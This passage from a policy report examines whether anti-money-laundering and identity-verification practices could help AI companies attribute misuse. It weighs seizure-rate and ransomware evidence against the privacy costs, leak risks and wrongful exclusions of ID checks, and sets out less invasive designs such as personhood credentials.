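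The DHS results don't apply directly to AI companies. DHS didn't name the vendors, and only some have identified themselves, so the published scores can't be used to judge how well Anthropic's contractor, Persona, performs. The 2025 document test also used cards from just two US states, while an AI company has to check passports and licences from much of the world, which is probably harder.

### How much criminal money authorities seize

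Experiments can show whether a particular check works, but governments introduced AML rules to reduce crime and take away its profits. Critics often judge them by the share of criminal money that authorities seize:

seizure rate = money seized ÷ criminal money in the same place and period

Authorities can count the top number if they keep good records. Nobody can count the bottom one.

The best-known estimate comes from Pietschmann and Walker's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a study for the UN's drugs and crime office. They combined earlier estimates and concluded that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available for laundering through the financial system in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. Authorities seized or froze "probably around 0.2%" of what criminals laundered this way, which implies roughly $3.2 billion.

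Europol published much higher rates in 2016. It found that authorities in the EU provisionally froze 2.2% of the estimated proceeds of crime and finally confiscated 1.1%. For the proceeds, it used an estimate from Transcrime, an Italian research centre, that illicit markets in the EU generate €110 billion a year.

Europol and the UN study estimate the amount of criminal money differently, so their figures don't show that European authorities are 11 times as good at freezing it as the world average. Europol's €110 billion is about 0.9% of the EU's economic output, while the UN study assumed that laundering amounts to 2.7% of the world's. If the EU's share were also 2.7%, Europol's 2.2% would become about 0.7%, and most of the gap would disappear.

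Each estimate also has a wide range. Pietschmann and Walker put the money available for laundering at 2.1% to 4% of world output. If seizures were $3.2 billion, the seizure rate would be between 0.14% and 0.26%. But their 2.1% to 4% range comes from comparing earlier studies, which may share mistakes, and they acknowledge that no method is a gold standard. They say that adding tax and customs offences could push the total above 4%.

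Europol's figure for confiscated money is also incomplete. Of the 28 countries then in the EU, 21 provided statistics, and only 15 national offices estimated how much their courts had finally confiscated. The true confiscation rate could therefore be higher than 1.1%, if the €110 billion is right. Confiscation can also take years, so the money courts take in one year may come from crimes committed long before.

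Wahl (2020), in *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*, notes that the European Commission was still using the €110 billion total, with 2% frozen and 1% confiscated, four years after Europol published its survey. The evidence suggests that authorities take a very small share of criminal money, probably no more than a few per cent. The data aren't precise enough for finer comparisons between countries or years.

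### Does a low seizure rate mean that the rules fail?

Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover. In his view, the rules cost banks, taxpayers and ordinary citizens more than they cost criminals.

Pol is persuasive on one point. If the purpose of AML rules were to earn back their cost through seizures, they would be a terrible investment, and even a tenfold error in the estimates wouldn't change that. But a seizure rate can't tell us how much crime the rules prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would make $300 billion a year without them:

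| Effect of the rules | Criminal income | Seized | Seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deter nobody | $300 billion | $600 million | 0.2% |
| They prevent half of all crime for profit | $150 billion | $300 million | 0.2% |

The seizure rate is the same in both outcomes, even though they are very different. AML rules might also reduce the profits of criminals who carry on. If a launderer keeps 10% of the money for disguising its source and the authorities seize 0.2%, the criminal loses 50 times as much to the launderer as to the authorities.

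This defence shows only that the rules could be working. Almost every country adopted similar ones, so researchers have no good comparison group, and defenders of AML can't reliably estimate how much crime it prevents either. The shell-company and bank experiments give some reason for doubt, since criminals who can easily get past a check have little reason to fear it.

Seizure rates also don't measure how bank records are used after a crime. US firms file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, and figures on their usefulness seem to conflict. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, reported that law enforcement had followed up a median of about 4% of its members' reports. But a 2020 study by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, estimated that 72% of investigators and other staff at six federal agencies had used bank filings to investigate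 crimes between 2015 and 2018.

Both kinds of figure can be right, because the 4% is a share of reports and the 72% is a share of people who might read them. The reports can be useful to most of those people even if most reports are never used. The 4% may also be too low, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank that filed it.

Neither figure shows how many cases would have failed without the reports. An investigator who searches the database for a suspect's name and finds a report has "used" it, whether or not it reveals anything new, such as another bank account. To measure the benefit, an agency could give some investigators the reports at once and others only after a few months, then compare how many suspects and accounts each group identified. Agencies might reasonably refuse to do this in serious cases, but they could try it with routine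 ones.

The case for financial records is stronger for attribution than for deterrence. Investigators regularly say that the records help them once they have a suspect. It is much less clear that the records reveal unknown criminals or deter many people from crime. Whether these benefits justify monitoring millions of innocent customers depends partly on how much privacy they lose.

### Ransomware payments

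Ransomware should be a favourable case for payment tracing. Attackers lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, almost always in cryptocurrency. The crime fails if nobody pays. Payments usually appear on a public ledger, and victims often tell the police where they sent the money. If tracing can't reduce this crime, it probably can't do much to deter people who misuse AI without earning anything.

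Ransomware payments fell after 2023. Chainalysis counted about $1.25 billion in 2023 and, in its first estimate, about $814 million in 2024, a drop of 35%. FinCEN found a similar drop in the payments that banks and other firms reported, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. The two counts aren't fully independent, since firms may use commercial tracing tools to prepare their reports, but their agreement makes a real decline likely.

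The trend since then is less encouraging. Chainalysis later raised its figure for 2024 to about $892 million. Its first count for 2025 was $820 million, apparently a further fall of 8%. But if it raises the 2025 figure by the same proportion as the 2024 one, the total will be about $899 million, slightly more than in 2024.

To decide whether tracing deserves credit, it helps to split the total into three parts:

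total payments = number of attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Tracing doesn't seem to have scared many attackers away. The number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by about 50% in 2025, though gangs exaggerate and some of those victims may never have been attacked. Taking that figure and the 8% fall in total payments at face value, the average received per claimed attack dropped by about 39%.

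Victims' behaviour explains the lower payments at least as well. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, found that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only about 25% did in late 2024. Organisations now have better backups, and many have learned that criminals don't always delete stolen data after a payment. Sanctions may contribute too, because an American company can break the law by paying a gang under US sanctions. That is an effect of attribution, although the sanctions work by discouraging victims from paying.

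Police operations are another possible cause. In February 2024, British, American and other agencies seized servers belonging to LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups. A few weeks later, a rival group, ALPHV, disappeared with a $22 million ransom, part of which it owed to the hacker who had carried out the attack. Both events made it harder for criminals to trust each other. Tracing helped investigators understand these groups, but the police also had access to LockBit's systems, and ALPHV largely caused its own final collapse.

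Investigators have recovered some ransoms by tracing payments. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, in May 2021. The FBI followed the coins across the ledger and recovered 63.7 of them in June. That was 85% of the bitcoin but only about half of the dollar value, because the price had fallen. To recover the coins, the FBI also needed the private key to the address that held them, and it never explained how it got the key. Such recoveries are worth a lot to the victims but are too rare to change the expected profit of a typical attack.

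### What carries over to AI companies

Banks were supposed to judge each customer's risk, but they mostly followed a standard routine instead. The same might happen at an AI company that tells its staff to look harder at suspicious customers. A fixed rule, such as requiring identification from everyone who wants a particular dangerous capability, would be easier to carry out. Misusers could predict it more easily, but the company could also more easily check whether its staff were applying it.

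AI companies can also copy the tests by hiring people to try to open accounts with forged documents, borrowed identities and newly formed shell companies, and counting how many succeed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published results of this kind. The success rate would be more informative than the number of people who passed verification, and a company could release it without explaining which forgeries worked.

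The problem of the one careless provider partly applies to AI services too. Only a few companies offer the most capable closed models, far fewer than the thousands of firms that sell shell companies, so they could conceivably all apply similar checks. Resellers are more like the firms that sell shell companies, because there are many of them, some are abroad, and a misuser needs only one that doesn't check its customers.

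Other parts of the financial system are poorly suited to catching or deterring AI misuse. A bank's monitoring will usually miss a small purchase of model access. Ransomware gangs have to receive money and eventually cash out, which gives investigators a second chance to find them. But someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, or asks for help with a biological weapon, may never receive any money. Investigators then have only the original purchase to trace and no profits to seize.

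Because AI companies can see the misuse itself, their reports could be fewer and better than the millions banks file. Banks send suspicious activity reports in a standard format to one agency, which stores them where investigators can search them. AI companies have no general equivalent. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and AI companies use that channel. For fraud, hacking or an attempt to design a weapon, they have to decide for themselves whom to tell and how much to reveal.

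Banks also have legal protection that AI companies mostly lack. A customer generally can't win a lawsuit against a US bank for filing a suspicious activity report, and Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial firms share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. An AI company that gives a rival a suspected misuser's name and card details may face legal risk under privacy and competition law. This could discourage AI companies from comparing customers to find a person who spreads misuse across several of them. Identity-check duties like those once proposed for cloud companies would give AI companies more customer names, but wouldn't by themselves let the companies compare those names.

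## Privacy losses and wrongful refusals for ordinary users

Nearly everyone whose identity an AI company checks has done nothing wrong. An AI company can link a customer's verified name to everything they have typed, so its records would do more harm than a bank's if someone stole them or a government demanded them. Some honest customers also lose access because they don't have the right documents or because software wrongly flags them for misuse.

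### What a name adds to a conversation history

People ask AI models about symptoms, debts, divorces and things they regret. If the company hasn't verified a user's identity, it usually stores these conversations under an email address and perhaps a partial card number. Someone who stole the conversations could often work out who the user is, since people mention their jobs and children, but would have to read them first. If the conversations were stored under verified names, the thief could search for a particular politician or ex-wife and find what they asked.

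A $20 charge from an AI company mostly shows that the customer uses AI, although Jessen notes that payment data is unusually informative because it shows what somebody cared about enough to buy. The charge affects privacy more by connecting the customer's AI account to the bank's file, and through it to a home address and other purchases.

Anthropic added identity checks to its consumer privacy policy in July 2026. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* lists the data Anthropic may collect: an image of the ID, the number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, and a face template (a set of measurements that software can compare with other faces). If this data leaks, a customer can't change their face the way they could replace a card number within days. Someone verifying an organisation with Anthropic needs their own government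 ID as well as the organisation's registration number, so an employee may have to submit a personal passport for their employer's account.

### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Persona, which holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, tells users that the business requesting the check decides how long to keep them, and that some records may have to be kept even after a deletion request. Anthropic confirms that it sets the limit, but its help page doesn't state it, and the Miami Herald reports that a spokesperson didn't either. Roblox, a game company that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately.

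Anthropic is much more specific about how long it stores conversations. Its *How long do you store my data?* gives the consumer periods below, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the API period.

| Record | Holder | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| ID image and selfie | Persona, with access for Anthropic | Not stated |
| Consumer conversations | Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
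| Conversations the user allows for training | Anthropic | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Conversations flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores |
| API requests and answers | Anthropic | Normally up to 30 days |
| Cardholder's identity | US issuing bank | 5 years after the account closes |

An automated flag alone can trigger the two-year period, so a mistaken flag can reduce an innocent user's privacy even if the company never bans them. API customers with confidential data can sometimes arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, from this arrangement unless the company makes an exception. A law firm that needs zero retention may have to use an older model.

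OpenAI also uses Persona. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that researchers found a three-year retention limit for biometric data in Persona's code, while OpenAI had told users it would keep such data for one year. Three years may be the longest setting Persona offers, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI kept data longer than it said it would.

Courts can override all of these retention periods. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement lasted until late September and covered the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

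### Leaks of identity documents

No leak of the documents that customers gave Anthropic or OpenAI for these checks appears to have become public. The closest precedent is probably the 2025 break-in at 5CA, a customer-service contractor for the messaging platform Discord. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the intruders may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which 5CA had because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. The intruders could also get names, network addresses, purchase histories and the last four digits of cards, so they might have been able to match some faces to payments. Anthropic also uses ID checks for appeals, though it says it doesn't copy the images.

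A far larger leak came in 2026 from IDScan, which checks driver's licences for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. Its stolen scans appeared on Nexus, a dark-web service that offered more than 153 million licences. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company's preliminary estimate was 13 to 15 million people. Repeat scans of the same licence might explain some of the gap, but IDScan hadn't seen the full set of stolen data and didn't explain its estimate. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the thieves also took nearly 600,000 medical cards, work permits and other sensitive records.

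The stolen scans included ultraviolet and infrared images, which show security features that document readers look for. Experts cited in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) warned that forgers could use these images as templates to fool automated checks. Such a leak harms the people whose licences were scanned and could make identity checks less reliable for everyone else.

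IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change this. Krebs also describes a survey of 26 ID-scanning vendors, ten of which published nothing about how long they keep images. In November, six members of Congress questioned five identity companies, including Persona, about their practices.

Shorter retention helps, but it doesn't protect people who take the check while a thief is already inside. The number of exposed documents is roughly

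checks per month × (months kept + months the thief has access)

Suppose a contractor does 100,000 checks a month (an invented figure) and a thief has access for five months, about as long as at IDScan. The thief can take 4.1 million documents if the contractor keeps them for three years, and still 600,000 if it keeps them for one month. Only a contractor that never stores the images avoids losing both the documents already on file and those that arrive while the thief has access.

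In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. Gioino (2026) reports that the files showed Persona comparing faces with watchlists and screening for politically exposed people. Persona later said that the files came from an isolated test system and exposed no personal data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona also said that no customer uses all 269 of its checks.

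Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, suffered a breach in 2026 that exposed workers' personal data. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a lawsuit alleging more than 40,000 victims. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over data that included biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. The victims weren't AI customers, but a breach at a contractor can also expose an AI company's own data.

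In March 2023, a software bug at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The same bug may have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

### Why most flagged accounts would be innocent

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate check can flag mostly honest people. Suppose that 10,000 of an AI company's 100 million accounts are malicious, and that an automated check catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers and the ones in the table are illustrative.) The check flags 9,000 malicious accounts and 999,900 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are right is

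9,000 / (9,000 + 999,900) ≈ 0.9%

To raise this share to half while still catching 90%, the check could flag only about one innocent account in 11,000. Payment signals are unlikely to be that precise. Several accounts on one card may belong to a reseller or to a parent with three children, and a customer whose card doesn't match their location may just be on holiday.

The company can do much better by checking only high-risk uses, such as requests for working attacks on software. Suppose a million accounts make such requests, including half of the malicious ones:

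| | All accounts | High-risk uses only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 100 million | 1 million |
| Malicious accounts among them | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Wrong flags | 999,900 | 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 31% |
| Malicious accounts missed overall | 1,000 | 5,500 |

The narrower check loses half of the correct flags but avoids 99% of the wrong ones. That would be a bad trade if the missed accounts were planning something catastrophic, but accounts with such plans are the most likely to need the high-risk capabilities.

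The harm to innocent users also depends on what the company does after flagging them. An automatic ban would hit all 999,900 of those flagged by the broad check, or all 9,950 flagged by the narrow one. If the company instead asks every flagged user for an ID, and its software wrongly rejects 3.15% of genuine documents, as the best document checker did in the US government's 2025 tests, about 31,500 innocent people would fail the first attempt under the broad check and about 310 under the narrow one. Most could presumably try again.

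### People who can't pass the check

A second attempt doesn't help someone without an accepted document. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official ID. In the United States, a 2023 survey by the University of Maryland found that nearly 21 million adult citizens had no current driver's licence, and about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. Many of these people wouldn't have bought an AI service anyway, so the totals overstate how many would lose access. But people without ID are more likely to be poor, and they would find it hardest to get a document just to use a chatbot.

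Payment requirements exclude a partly different group. In 2023, 4.2% of US households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. People in these households can use prepaid cards to pay online. Misusers can also use prepaid cards to hide their identities, but a company that treats the cards as suspicious for that reason will tend to flag people who can't get another kind.

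Valid ID may not be enough either. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI lets each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days and warns that some organisations may not qualify. The 90-day limit could hinder a freelance developer who sets up accounts for several clients. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complains that Persona accepted their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access. It is unclear how common this is, because this is a single complaint and OpenAI doesn't publish its failure rate.

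People in countries that an AI company doesn't support may fail verification whatever documents they have. Some will turn to resellers, which puts honest researchers and students in the same accounts as misusers. A strict country rule can therefore make both groups harder to identify.

### Do people avoid sensitive topics when someone is watching?

People who can pass the check might still stop asking about abortion, depression or extremist politics once their names are on their accounts. Researchers have studied this effect with other kinds of surveillance, but haven't tested it well for AI.

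Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. In June 2013, midway through this period, Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the US government. Views had been rising and stood at about 3 million just before the revelations, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Reading about terrorism is legal, so the decline was probably due largely to people suppressing lawful curiosity. The study can't completely rule out that a change in the news at the same time caused the decline.

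Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* covered more subjects and countries. They had people rate 282 Google search terms for how likely each was to get a user into trouble, then compared search volumes in 11 countries before and after Snowden's revelations. Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell. Outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects fell too.

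An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) gives better causal evidence, though it measured what people said they would do. She reminded a random subset of 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity, then showed all of them a Facebook post about US airstrikes and asked whether they would comment. The reminder made some participants, especially those who considered surveillance justified, less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular.

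From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before they could post comments. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it hadn't clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran two of the country's largest sites.

I expect an effect in the same direction for AI, since conversations with a model can be more intimate than searches, but nobody knows how large it would be. A company could measure it by introducing verification in randomly chosen regions first and comparing the share of conversations on sensitive but lawful subjects there with the share elsewhere.

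### Government access to payment records

The US Constitution gives payment records little protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a man's bank records with subpoenas that a lower court considered defective. The Supreme Court held that this didn't violate his Fourth Amendment rights, because he had revealed the information to the bank. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

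Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies that want a customer's bank records must generally tell the customer and give them time to object, but the Act has large exceptions, including for grand jury subpoenas and suspicious activity reports. The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a phone company's detailed records of where a customer had been. But the Court said its decision left *Miller* in place.

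Cryptocurrency users have tried to get the same protection and failed. Agents traced payments to the abuse site Welcome to Video and subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase to identify the customers who had sent them, including Richard Gratkowski. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that Gratkowski had no constitutional privacy interest in either the public ledger or Coinbase's records. James Harper's case affects more innocent people, because the tax authorities demanded records on more than 14,000 Coinbase customers without suspecting each one individually. Harper lost on appeal in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

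Investigators may have to notify a customer if they ask a bank for records of a $20 payment to an AI company, but the law on communications records doesn't require notice if they subpoena the AI company for the customer's name and card number. Conversations have stronger protection, and resemble the location records in *Carpenter* more than a bank statement. But once an AI company has verified its customers' names, investigators can ask whether a particular person has an account, then seek a warrant for that person's conversations.

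Europeans have stronger rights to challenge access to their bank records. In *M.N. and Others v. San Marino* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that bank documents are part of a person's private life. It found a violation because a customer who wasn't a suspect had no effective way to contest the copying of their records. EU data protection law also restricts what companies can do with personal data, and a separate directive covers its use by the police.

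But European governments don't collect less financial information. Jessen describes how anti-money-laundering rules there conflict with privacy law by making financial firms store large amounts of data. From July 2027, EU rules will also ban crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts.

In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) reported that French AI experts had warned their president that the US plan to check foreign cloud customers put privacy and trade secrets at risk. Allison and Triolo also thought the plan could help European activists challenge transfers of personal data to the United States.

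### The case for asking for names

Companies that run identity checks argue that without them, users can lose access entirely. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Techzine, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew the models from everyone. With checks in place, it might have kept them available to Americans.

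SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said Anthropic's checks apply to a small group of individual users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. OpenAI says verification helps it keep advanced models widely available despite a small minority of developers who deliberately break its rules.

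These arguments seem right when the company would otherwise have banned the user or withheld the model, because an honest person with a passport is then better off with an identity check. The arguments don't justify asking for a name when the company could have safely offered the same service without one. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company to tell them which case applies.

### Designs that collect less

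The narrow check in the table above is the simplest design, and AI companies already use versions of it. With this check, a company would not learn the names of people behind ordinary misuse such as phishing and romance scams, and would have to rely on linking accounts instead.

A company could also delete the ID after the check and keep only the result. To stop a banned customer from reusing the document, it could store a keyed hash of the ID number, like the ones payment companies use for card fingerprints. A computer can quickly reverse an ordinary hash of a nine-digit number by trying all billion possible values, but a keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The company can still link accounts, but it can no longer give an investigator the name.

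Some checks need only one fact, for example that the user is over 18 or lives in a supported country. A government can sign each fact on a digital ID separately, so the user can show one and hide the rest. Many mobile driver's licences can already do this. Because Anthropic doesn't accept them, its users have to show the whole document. Proof of age alone is almost no help in identifying who misused a service, since thousands of people could provide the same proof.

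*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes something more useful against repeat offenders. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that somebody is a real person and gives them at most one credential, which contains a secret *k*. When the person joins a service *s*, their device computes

code = *F*(*k*, *s*)

where *F* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The device also proves, without revealing *k*, that the code comes from a valid credential. The same person always gets the same code at the same service, so a ban can follow them to a new account. At another service they get a different code, and the two companies can't match them even if they cooperate with the issuer.

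This allows the first level of attribution, linking accounts, but only within one company. It doesn't allow naming people or following a misuser from one AI company to another. It could still make misuse more expensive. The three developers that Anthropic accused in February used about 24,000 accounts, and requiring a different person's credential for each would have meant finding 24,000 people. If each person rented theirs out for $20 (an invented price), the credentials would cost $480,000, or 3 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. A large company could afford that, but it would hurt a small reseller. Adler and colleagues recognise that people may lend or sell credentials, and suggest measures such as expiry dates. They also see a risk in letting one issuer decide who counts as a person. Having several issuers reduces that risk, but a person might then get a credential from each.

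A third party can hold a user's identity and reveal it only under a court order, so that it remains possible to name someone. Card payments already work roughly like this, with the bank holding the name. A purpose-built system could be safer if the third party encrypted each name and split the key among an identity company, a privacy regulator and a court. Any two of them would have to cooperate to read a name, so a thief who broke into only one couldn't read any.

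Allison and Triolo suggest a related arrangement for large training runs. AI developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information. US cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had reported. The US government would give up its direct view of foreign customers and depend on other governments to tell it about suspicious ones.

Holding names separately makes attribution slower and prevents the AI company from warning a competitor about a misuser by name. How well it protects users from the government depends on the legal standard for obtaining the names. If a subpoena were enough, as it is for most bank records, the design would guard against thieves and curious employees but do little about the surveillance that made people avoid those Wikipedia articles.
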